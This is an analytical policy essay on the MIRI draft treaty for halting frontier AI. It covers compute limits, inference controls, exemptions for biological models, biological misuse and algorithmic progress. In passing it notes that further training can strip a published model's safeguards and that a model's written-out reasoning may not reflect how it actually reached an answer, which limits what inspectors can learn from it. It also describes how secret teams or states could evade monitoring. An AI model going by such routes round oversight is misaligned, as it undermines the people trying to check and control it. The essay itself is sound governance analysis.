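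Safety evaluations can require a large training run because testers sometimes train a model further to find out what it can do. The exemption clause refers to runs above the 10²⁴ ceiling but not to the lower cap on training older models. Evaluators might therefore be unable to study the strongest existing models as thoroughly as they would like.

### Further training of older models

Further training of models made before the agreement is capped at 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues therefore do not try to stop people from using these models. They think governments could still prevent large modifications, which need a lot of computing power. Sixteen H100s would take about 73 days to reach the cap.

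The cap would block some important improvements. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training an earlier model, V3. The draft's estimates, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, suggest that this step took about ten times the cap, though both figures are rounded.

Smaller modifications would remain easy. Without approval, someone could take an existing model that uses 100 billion weights and train it on about 17 billion tokens of new text, using less than 10²² FLOP. Ansari cites research showing that further training can disable a model's safeguards, and the training limits would not prevent anyone from doing this to a published model. The draft also sets the cap for each run without saying how to count several runs on the same model.

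### What other proposals would permit

Miotti's 2023 treaty and the moratorium that civil society groups demanded in September 2026 would both take away products that people use every day, but they would make inspection easier because inspectors would have fewer lawful uses of large clusters to tell apart from unlawful ones. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, would leave every existing model in use. Anthropic has also called for a verifiable international mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

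The MIRI draft has neither Aguirre's cap on running speed nor an explicit ban on AI that improves AI, like the one in *A Narrow Path*. The lack of such a ban mattered little while models were poor at research.

### Whether existing models can do AI research

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that just running existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They accepted that a model able to automate much of AI research would change this. Governments would then have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expected those controls to be more invasive.

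Companies now claim much more for their models. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

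Both companies evaluated themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help is useful but could not run a research programme.

Public tests also show rapid progress. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* describes a test that gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they could pass nearly all of it. But reproducing a known result is easier than discovering a new one, and Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

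*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on something closer to original work. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting pieces of research. This is the best independent evidence that models still lack judgement, although it comes from only two cases and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

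The field as a whole has not visibly sped up in 2026 either. In Epoch AI's September data, the best score on its capabilities index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sharp acceleration at the end. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These trends make it unlikely that AI has greatly sped up AI development so far, but they do not rule out a small effect, because the index also depends on how much computing power companies buy, and new methods take months to reach finished models.

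One reason for the gap between the companies' figures and the trends is that faster coding does not speed up everything else. The Next Web and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures for Claude's share of Anthropic's code, but both report that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

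1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people must check what it does.

Even a 1.35-fold speedup would matter to a halt if forbidden research continued in secret. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate used earlier, developers need about 25 months to cut the computation needed for a given capability tenfold. At 1.35 times that pace, they would need about 19.

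Secrecy might also become easier. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path to 100 people being able to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That is a company's forecast, but at the lower ratio a secret team of ten could do the work of a thousand. The MIRI draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to expose forbidden research, and a team of ten is much less likely than a team of a thousand to include someone who would reveal it.

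A halt would at least stop much of this trend, because nobody could train stronger general models to replace the existing ones. People might still get more out of old models, for example with better instructions or software that lets many copies work together. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods. But the article that lets the body test models covers only those trained or retrained under the agreement. The strongest models would be older than the agreement, so their owners could avoid the tests by leaving them unchanged.

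A treaty meant to last decades cannot safely assume that existing models would be little help to a forbidden research programme, because a leading developer says its model already leads a quarter of such work. The evidence does not prove that existing models could carry out such a programme by themselves.

### Which controls on inference would work

Most of the twenty controls Ansari examined already exist in some commercial form. Large providers identify account holders, count the computation in each request, limit how many requests a customer can send and suspend customers who break the rules. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, and Google keeps them for 90 days. Under a halt, providers could use the same systems to look for customers running large numbers of agents on AI research.

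These controls work best against people with few resources. Ansari judges thirteen of the twenty adequate against such a user, six against a moderately capable one and only three against a user with the resources of a state. If a state runs the model on its own computers, seventeen fail and the other three work only in part. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but the decline has a clear cause, since most of the controls depend on an honest provider and a state that runs its own model takes over that role.

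The MIRI draft would partly solve that problem by putting inspectors in every member's large data centres, but their main task would be to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing dangerous research, and that nobody knows how much harder. AI companies already monitor for users seeking help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how many they miss.

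AI research would probably be even harder to recognise. Google lets its customers filter four kinds of content: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A filter for forbidden research would have to distinguish a question about training a permitted weather model from one about training a banned general model, and the code might be the same for both. Inspectors could also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, but Ansari warns that this text may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

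Closer monitoring would also reduce users' privacy. Ansari compares checking individual queries to surveillance of communications, and says it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow enough of it for effective enforcement. A company might let inspectors see its electricity bills but not every question its engineers asked a model.

None of these controls would reach someone who runs a downloaded model at home or in a small office. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with about a trillion weights at one byte per weight. Ansari concludes that only controlling the chips themselves could cover such cases.

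### What a halt starting now would have to add

A halt that began in late 2026 would need rules for inference from its first day. Governments should start by testing every existing frontier model, including those that companies have not released, for its ability to do AI research. The MIRI draft does not distinguish between public and private models, so OpenAI could keep running the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for its own purposes.

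Models that did well on these tests should run only in monitored data centres, with limits on how many copies may work together on one project. Inspectors would need access to records of that work. The draft's research ban would presumably already apply to a company that ordered its models to do forbidden research, but most of the checks the draft describes are on people. Interviewing staff would reveal little if a handful of them had left most of the work to machines.

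The draft would also have to stop developers from publishing the weights of any model that could do substantial AI research. Governments would need to agree on this before the halt began, because a company that expected the ban could release its best model the week before. For weights already public, governments could only limit the size of the clusters people may keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. Eight H100s would still have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run most open models, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

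These additions would take away some of the MIRI draft's appeal. Ordinary users could keep their chatbots, but companies would have to record much more of what customers did with the strongest models, and some customers would lose access. A government that wanted to avoid such controls would have to withdraw the strongest models or accept the risk that they would help someone evade the ban. Delaying the halt would make this choice harder, because each new generation of models would probably be better at AI research than the last.

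## Which AI for biology and medicine would be permitted

The MIRI draft permits and encourages research on an application if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery and materials science. Scher and colleagues want to stop people from building more capable general models while letting them build useful narrow ones. A badly drawn line between the two would probably do the most harm in medicine.

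The rule on application research is open to dispute because it appears twice in the same article with different wording. The first version restricts such research only if it advances general capabilities "toward ASI levels", ASI being artificial superintelligence. The second version omits those words. Suppose a company finds a way to make a language model weigh several possible diagnoses at once, and the same method makes the model slightly better at law and engineering. The first version would not restrict this work, because the model is still nowhere near superintelligence, but the second would not permit it, because the work has advanced general capabilities. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would have to decide. It could also place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

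Permitted research is still subject to the training limits, which are in a separate article and apply to DNA models as well as chatbots. A drug company would need an exemption from the technical body for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, even if another article encourages its research.

Hospitals would also worry that they might have to show patients' records to the technical body's staff. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must give the staff supervised access to all the training data, and may lose approval if it refuses. The draft requires logs of who has seen the data and protection against copying, but the body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Many hospitals would probably keep their models below 10²² FLOP to avoid this.

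### How the models differ

A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learns from shapes that laboratories have measured, and it can output only predicted shapes.

To train a protein language model, the developer hides some of the amino acids in protein sequences, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. *AI for Biologists* (2026) gives the example of ESM2, a popular model that can score a mutation in a protein it has never encountered. Researchers adapt such models to many tasks and can also turn them into structure predictors. According to *Protein Large Language Models* (2025), the developers of ESM2 scaled it up to 15 billion weights and added a component that predicts shapes, creating the structure predictor ESMFold. A later model in the family, ESM3, takes in a protein's sequence, structure and function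 together, according to *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life* (2025).

Genome models are broader still, because DNA encodes both RNA and proteins, and a single model can help with questions about all three. Many of them predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot's underlying model predicts the next word. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model that was trained on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms and can process a million letters at once. It predicts which mutations are likely to cause disease and can generate new DNA as long as the genome of a small bacterium. The team also used it to locate the genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in its training data.

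Evo 2 was designed to be a generalist within biology, but it cannot read English or write a computer program. If "general cognitive capabilities" included breadth within a single science, the MIRI rule would cover some of the most useful models in biology, so negotiators would need to define the phrase as ability across unrelated fields.

Medical image classifiers are among the narrowest AI systems in medicine. Developers train them on scans that doctors have labelled, and a typical one estimates the probability that a mammogram shows a tumour. Clinical language models are among the most general, because developers usually make them by training a general language model further on medical text. Such a model can summarise a patient's notes or suggest a diagnosis, but its usefulness to a doctor comes mostly from general abilities, so it can usually also draft a contract or correct a program.

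### How much computation the models take

Most biological models are far smaller than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 genome models, the largest with 7 billion weights. A few biological models, however, have exceeded the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

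The usual rule of six operations per weight and token gives an estimate for them. In a model that reads DNA one letter at a time, each letter is a token. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so it took about

6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

EDEN, a family of models trained on DNA that the British company Basecamp Research collected from microbes around the world, comes out slightly lower. The largest model has 28 billion weights and was trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA, according to The Decoder's *UK startup turns planetary biodiversity into AI-generated drug candidates*.

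The table lists these estimates alongside figures for some smaller biological models and two general language models from the Qwen3 family. The Qwen3 figures come from *UberWeb* (2026), the ESM2-150M and ProtBERT figures from *ProtModernBERT* (2026), and the xTrimoPGLM-100B figure from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

| Model | Learned from | Training compute (FLOP) | A new run of this size under the MIRI draft |
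|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Proteins | 10²¹ | Free |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10²¹ | Free |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 1.0 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Qwen3-4B | General text | 8.6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| EDEN, largest version | DNA | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| Qwen3-8B | General text | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
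| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

The rule of thumb is rough. *ProtModernBERT* treats its result as a lower bound on the compute actually used, and the rule fits Evo 2 less well than a standard language model because Evo 2 has an unusual design. But Evo 2 would fall below the ceiling only if the estimate were more than twice the true figure.

A compute ceiling alone would therefore forbid successors to the largest genome models. It also would not separate genome models from chatbots, since EDEN and Qwen3-8B used almost the same amount of computation. The genome model Evo 2 is even above the ceiling, while the chatbot Qwen3-4B is below it.

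Specialised structure predictors have more room under the compute ceiling. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised models, the category that includes AlphaFold. At that ratio, a specialised counterpart of xTrimoPGLM-100B would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval but no exemption. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of the largest specialised models has recently grown by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, they would reach the ceiling in about three and a half years, although the data are consistent with growth factors from 1.1 to 7.4 a year.

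Inspectors could easily find a project on the scale of Evo 2. NVIDIA, which helped develop it, reports that the largest version was trained on 2,048 H100s, which is 128 times the limit of 16 that anyone could keep without monitoring. A team with only 16 would need about four and a half years to do the same training.

### Five tests of whether a model is narrow

If inspectors cannot tell a genome model from a chatbot by its compute, they need another way to decide which models to exempt. The MIRI draft names medical technology as a candidate for exemption but gives no method for checking that a medical model is narrow. The five tests below are a synthesis and do not come from any treaty text, but developers would have to submit most of the required information anyway.

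1. Training data: did the developer use only data from the field, such as DNA or scans, or also broad text and computer code?
2. General tasks: can the finished model do useful work outside its field, such as programming or mathematics?
3. Independent action: can the model pursue a goal through many steps, for instance by running software, without a person approving each one?
4. Descent: did the developer start from the weights of a general model?
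5. Reuse of methods: would the way the developer trained the model help someone else to train a general model more cheaply?

Before training starts, inspectors could check a model's data, its methods and which earlier models it derives from, because the draft already requires developers to hand over their code and data. They would have to wait until the model exists to test whether it can perform general tasks or act independently. An exemption should therefore come in two stages, first to train the model and then, after testing, to use or publish it.

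The test of training data needs a numerical limit, but a percentage would be a poor choice. If a treaty let developers mix in 1% of general text, they could use 1.6 × 10²² FLOP to train a model the size of EDEN on that text, which is more than anyone could use to train a general model without approval. A safer rule would count the computation used on general text and code separately, and apply the ordinary limits to that part alone. The count would not be exact, because training on one kind of data can improve a model's performance on another, but the rule would stop a company from training a chatbot inside a drug-discovery project.

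Here is how six typical cases would come out:

| Case | Training data | General tasks | Independent action | General ancestor | Reusable methods | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure predictor | Narrow | No | No | No | Possibly | Permit |
| Large genome model | Narrow | No | No | No | Probably | Exempt, using known methods |
| Radiology classifier | Narrow | No | No | No | Unlikely | Permit |
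| Clinical assistant adapted from a general model | Broad | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Treat as a general model |
| General agent that plans laboratory work | Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No new ones |
| Drug-design model trained from scratch | Narrow | No | No | No | Possibly | Exempt if above the ceiling |

The radiology classifier is the easiest case to decide. Suppose one has 100 million weights, and its developer trains it ten times over on ten million scans, each cut into 1,000 patches. That takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what anyone could use without permission. If a hospital product uses a general model to help write full reports, inspectors should treat it as a clinical assistant rather than a classifier. The structure predictor is nearly as easy, provided that inspectors review any new training method before its developer publishes it.

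The genome model, Evo 2, passes every test except, perhaps, the one on reuse of methods. It has a new architecture called StripedHyena 2. Brixi and colleagues report that at the size of the larger Evo 2, this architecture trains up to 1.3 times as fast as a well-optimised Transformer, the design behind most chatbots, on sequences of 16,000 tokens, and three times as fast on sequences of a million. If the 1.3-fold speedup carried over to text, it would be worth about three months of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate. It would not get a developer under the compute ceiling, which limits operations rather than hours, but it would shorten breakout time. Some of the paper's contributors also have ties to general AI developers. One of the lead contributors also worked for Liquid AI, which makes general language models, and another contributor, Greg Brockman, co-founded OpenAI.

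A treaty could handle this by limiting exempted genome models to methods that general developers already know. The loss to biology might be small. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, by the developers of EDEN, compares three leading designs at several sizes and reports that the ordinary Transformer learned biology best as it grew. On their own data, Brixi and colleagues found instead that StripedHyena 2 improved more with scale than a Transformer did. Nobody can be sure that the loss would be small, but at least one state-of-the-art genome model has been built without a new architecture.

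Inspectors should refuse a medical exemption to a clinical assistant adapted from a general model, even though it is medical technology. The assistant keeps the general model's broad ability, and a larger training run would improve its reasoning about machine learning as well as medicine. Refusal would harm patients less than it seems to, because the draft freely allows 17 billion tokens of further training for a model with 100 billion weights, which would cover 17 million clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each. That is enough to teach an old model about new drugs and guidelines, although it might not make the model much better at diagnosis.

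A general agent that plans laboratory work fails every test. It can read the literature, choose an experiment, write the code to analyse the results and decide what to try next. A system that can plan experiments on cells can probably also plan experiments on neural networks, even though its makers may intend it only for biology. A halt starting now would need controls on inference, and agents that exist when it begins could stay in use under those controls. But a moratorium is meant to prevent new and stronger agents, however much good they might do in a laboratory.

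EDEN, a drug-design model trained from scratch, is an example of the last case. It passes the tests and would need an exemption only because of its size. The difficulty comes after training, when a company can connect it to a general assistant. Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research* describes a connector that lets Claude use EDEN to design antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. EDEN by itself is narrow and cannot pursue a goal, but a general assistant that can use it is an agent with a drug-design laboratory's tools. Inspectors would have to test the combination that a company offers, and repeat the test whenever someone connected a narrow model to a new assistant.

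### The separate danger of misuse

A model can pass all five tests and still be dangerous. The tests measure how close a model is to general AI, but a malicious user may want only a narrow ability, such as predicting which changes would make a virus spread more easily. In Epoch AI's survey, 38 models had been trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Such models can help design vaccines or anticipate new variants, and the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

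The revoked US order of 2023 required developers to report a model trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times below its threshold for general models. The smaller version of Evo 2 is at that threshold, and xTrimoPGLM-100B is six times above it. The MIRI draft would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, ten times lower, so inspectors would see all of these models. But its training and research articles have no separate rule for biological misuse, and they encourage drug discovery. A presumption of approval for medical technology could give the least scrutiny to the models with the most potential for misuse.

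Lowering the compute limits for biology would not help much. Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data hold back biological AI more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. A small model trained on the right data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on data about harmless bacteria.

In the survey, only 2.5% of all models had a documented risk assessment before release, and only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. Frontier language models account for more than half of those safeguards, and 95% of frontier language models have at least one, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Many biological models have no obvious harmful use and need no safeguard, so the gap is less alarming than it may seem. Still, the companies a halt would restrain already take the most care over biological risk, while most of the developers it would leave alone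 have documented no precautions.

The methods differ as well. Providers of frontier language models mostly filter requests and answers while the model runs, which they can do because users reach the model through the company's own computers. Among the few biological models with safeguards, only 6% work this way, and about a third leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. Brixi and colleagues did this for Evo 2, excluding all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model's scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins work, and when the researchers tried to make it produce such a protein, it did hardly better than chance.

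That is a good result for the model as released, but its makers also published the weights. Epoch AI warns that anyone who has the weights can train such a model on the missing data and recover the ability. The compute limits would not prevent this. With 10²² FLOP, someone could train the larger Evo 2 on about 42 billion more letters of DNA without permission, which is enough to cover many virus genomes because they are short.

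A treaty that limited biological risk itself would need an estimate of that risk, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support one. They were trying to derive a limit that all companies could share. They defined expected harm as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success, and looked for the increase that AI causes. They could fill in rough numbers for cyberattacks, but not for biological weapons. They also point out that publishing a model's weights can be more dangerous than offering the model through a public service, since users can copy it and remove its protections.

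Governments would therefore have to regulate biological misuse by other means, with or without a moratorium. They could license access to the most dangerous pathogen data, forbid the open release of models trained on it, and require DNA synthesis companies to check what customers order. These measures would apply to small models as well as large ones. They would be somewhat at odds with the academic habit of openness, since universities build most of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey and nearly half of all the models surveyed come with public training data. But they would interfere with far less research than a compute limit low enough to catch every dangerous model.

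### What medicine would lose

Most of the AI that biologists use today would remain legal under a moratorium, and developers could keep improving some of it. Protein models have particular room to grow. ESM3 learned from 2.78 billion protein sequences, according to *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale* (2025). If these average 250 amino acids each, a developer could train a model with 2 billion weights on all of them without needing permission, and a model with 200 billion weights without exceeding the ceiling. Genome models would reach the ceiling much sooner, because developers train them on trillions of letters.

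Even for genomes, a larger model is not always much better. The larger Evo 2 took about 22 times as much computation to train as the smaller one. Brixi and colleagues tested how well various models recognise harmful single-letter mutations in the protein-coding parts of genes. The larger version came fourth and the smaller one fifth, behind more specialised models such as AlphaMissense. Size helped more in other tasks, such as completing a gene from its beginning. Evo 2 ranked first on mutations outside the protein-coding regions, which many clinical reports leave out. A classifier built on it scored 0.95 at separating harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

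People would keep these tools, since nobody would have to delete a published model. *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's review of the Evo 2 model's first year, reports more than 100,000 downloads. It also describes the design of a complete genome for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, as a step towards treating infections that antibiotics cannot cure. That genome is small, with only 11 genes. Larger designs might need larger models, which would depend on exemptions under a halt.

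Freezing general models would be the greater loss, though it is hard to establish how much recent discoveries owe to them. In the EDEN connector, the narrow model, EDEN, does the biological work, and Claude makes it easier to use. Anthropic credits EDEN with peptides of which 97% were active in the laboratory, but that figure is the developer's own, and killing bacteria in a dish does not show that a peptide would cure a patient. A halt would leave both EDEN and the existing Claude in place.

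This example doesn't show what stronger general models would do. Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases assumes systems far more capable than today's, so it could be right even if current models are poor scientists. Anyone who accepts the forecast should expect a halt to mean giving up very large medical benefits.

A hypothetical example shows how the deaths from delay compare with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose stronger general models would prevent a tenth of those deaths that narrow AI would not, and that a halt delays this by 20 years. The delay would then lead to 120 million deaths. That is less than the 800 million expected deaths from a 10% risk of extinction but more than the 80 million from a 1% risk. To break even, the halt would have to remove a 1.5% risk. In practice it would have to remove somewhat more, because it might collapse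 after people had borne the delay but before they got the full protection. The calculation counts only people alive today, and those who also give weight to future generations would accept a halt at a much lower risk.

Someone with an incurable disease would almost certainly miss the cure if it were delayed by 20 years, whereas everybody shares the extinction risk. Such patients might reasonably oppose a halt that the average person should support, and governments that wanted a halt would owe them something in return.

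The most useful compensation might be data. If Epoch AI is right that data limit biological AI more than computation does, governments could speed up permitted research by paying for measurements, such as more protein structures, carefully labelled scans and sequences from unstudied species. Basecamp Research sent more than 200 expeditions to over 30 countries to gather the DNA used to train EDEN, and its models improved with the quality and variety of the data as well as with size. No article of the MIRI draft would restrict such work.

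## Restricting research so that the ban does not wear away

The MIRI draft would let biologists improve narrow models but forbid much of the research that makes general AI better. Without that rule, algorithmic progress would make a fixed compute ceiling less effective every year.

### How quickly a fixed ceiling weakens

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP of training today, exactly the MIRI ceiling, and better methods divide that amount by r each year. The requirement falls to 10²² FLOP after

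t = ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

At that point, anyone with 16 H100s could train such a model in about a week without telling the authorities. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall to the ceiling in the same t years, and to the monitoring threshold after 2t years.

With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, t is about 4.2 years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from more than 200 test results for models built between 2012 and 2023. They began with a standard formula for how badly a model predicts text:

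error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each weight and each word of data count for more every year, and calculated how fast that had to happen to explain the results. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The NeurIPS version of the paper gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold to 1.5-fold fall each year. The estimate also leaves out post-training, which has become much more important since 2023.

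Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used newer data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 tests into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Their average for k was 0.168, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But they could estimate k only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Their full range runs from 1 to 50, and at 1 the ceiling would never weaken at all.

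On the same scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that they would have gained about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. If methods and data kept improving as before, a halt that froze only training compute would therefore let capability rise at more than half the usual pace.

The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any before them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted toward the lines the author trusts most. The author expected it to fall about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

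These last figures measure catch-up, or how quickly developers find ways to match existing results with less computation. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, is part of what makes catching up easier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. But distillation cannot take a developer past the best existing model. During a halt, the catch-up rates would help estimate how soon small training runs could reproduce today's frontier models, while the lower rates would be better for estimating how soon someone could surpass them.

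| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction | Range | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, best models | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, one author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | Not given | 1.7 years |
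| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | Not given | 1.1 years |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of 2 to 6 times a year, and Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Even at 2 times a year, the ceiling would last only 6.6 years, far short of the decades that MIRI has in mind. At 16 times a year, inspectors would have to cut the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to one within the first year just to keep the limit as effective as before.

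Progress would probably slow under a halt, though, even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computation may explain most of the measured gains, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers could no longer increase the size of their training runs, they would stop getting gains of this kind and would have to find new ideas instead. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. Better data may also explain much of recent progress, and a compute ceiling would do little to stop people improving their data.

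An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another invention of that size would reduce a job of 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.4 × 10²³. Inspectors could anticipate a steady decline and lower the ceiling in time, but they might learn of a jump only after someone had used it.

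### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
- decentralised training, which spreads one training run over many sites, and methods designed to get round the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
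- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Decentralised training could defeat the rule on small clusters. One unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hundred of them working together without losing efficiency would need about a week. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that leading companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on how to do this efficiently. More efficient chips would also help a cheat, because a secret data centre that used less electricity would be easier to hide.

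The Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop people from doing prohibited work, and from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or supplying controlled tools and chips for it. Scher and colleagues make the list long so that each government is responsible for its own part if a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to use chips in a third.

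The largest gap in the proposal is that it does not specify which methods belong in which class. The division would decide, and could later revise its decisions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to check such a ban but deliberately leaves open what it should cover. Breaches of a ban on training any new language model would be fairly easy to recognise, whereas a ban on "significant" improvements would require a judgement about every experiment.

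Alignment research is the most awkward case, because the halt is mainly meant to give it time. A method that made models follow instructions more reliably would probably also make them more capable. The article on restricted research has no separate exemption for alignment, so the division would have to either monitor such a method or forbid it. Forbidding too many such methods could slow alignment research and prolong the halt.

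Improvements in training data are almost as difficult to restrict. Scher expects that an agreement might need to cover them, but finds them hard to define and detect. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers.

A ban could greatly reduce research even if governments caught few offenders, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher and colleagues think governments could begin by restricting funding and publication. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a fall to 10% would stretch the times in the table tenfold, from 4.2 years to 42 and from 1.1 years to 11. That is probably too hopeful, because the people who carried on might include a well-funded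 state project with very able staff, and the first few researchers in a field usually achieve more per person than the last few thousand. Still, even an imperfectly enforced ban could make a ceiling last a decade or more instead of a few years.

### Precedents in secrecy law

The closest legal precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building atomic weapons or producing their fuel secret by default, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it includes even a weapon design that a private physicist works out at home. Scher and colleagues would have the Research Controls division decide from day to day what the research restrictions cover, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets.

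Nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court might have decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but the government dropped the case as moot. An American ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question, and would probably be challenged much sooner, because AI researchers publish constantly and many would object. If a court suspended the ban, the United States would be breaking its promise while China might still be keeping its own.

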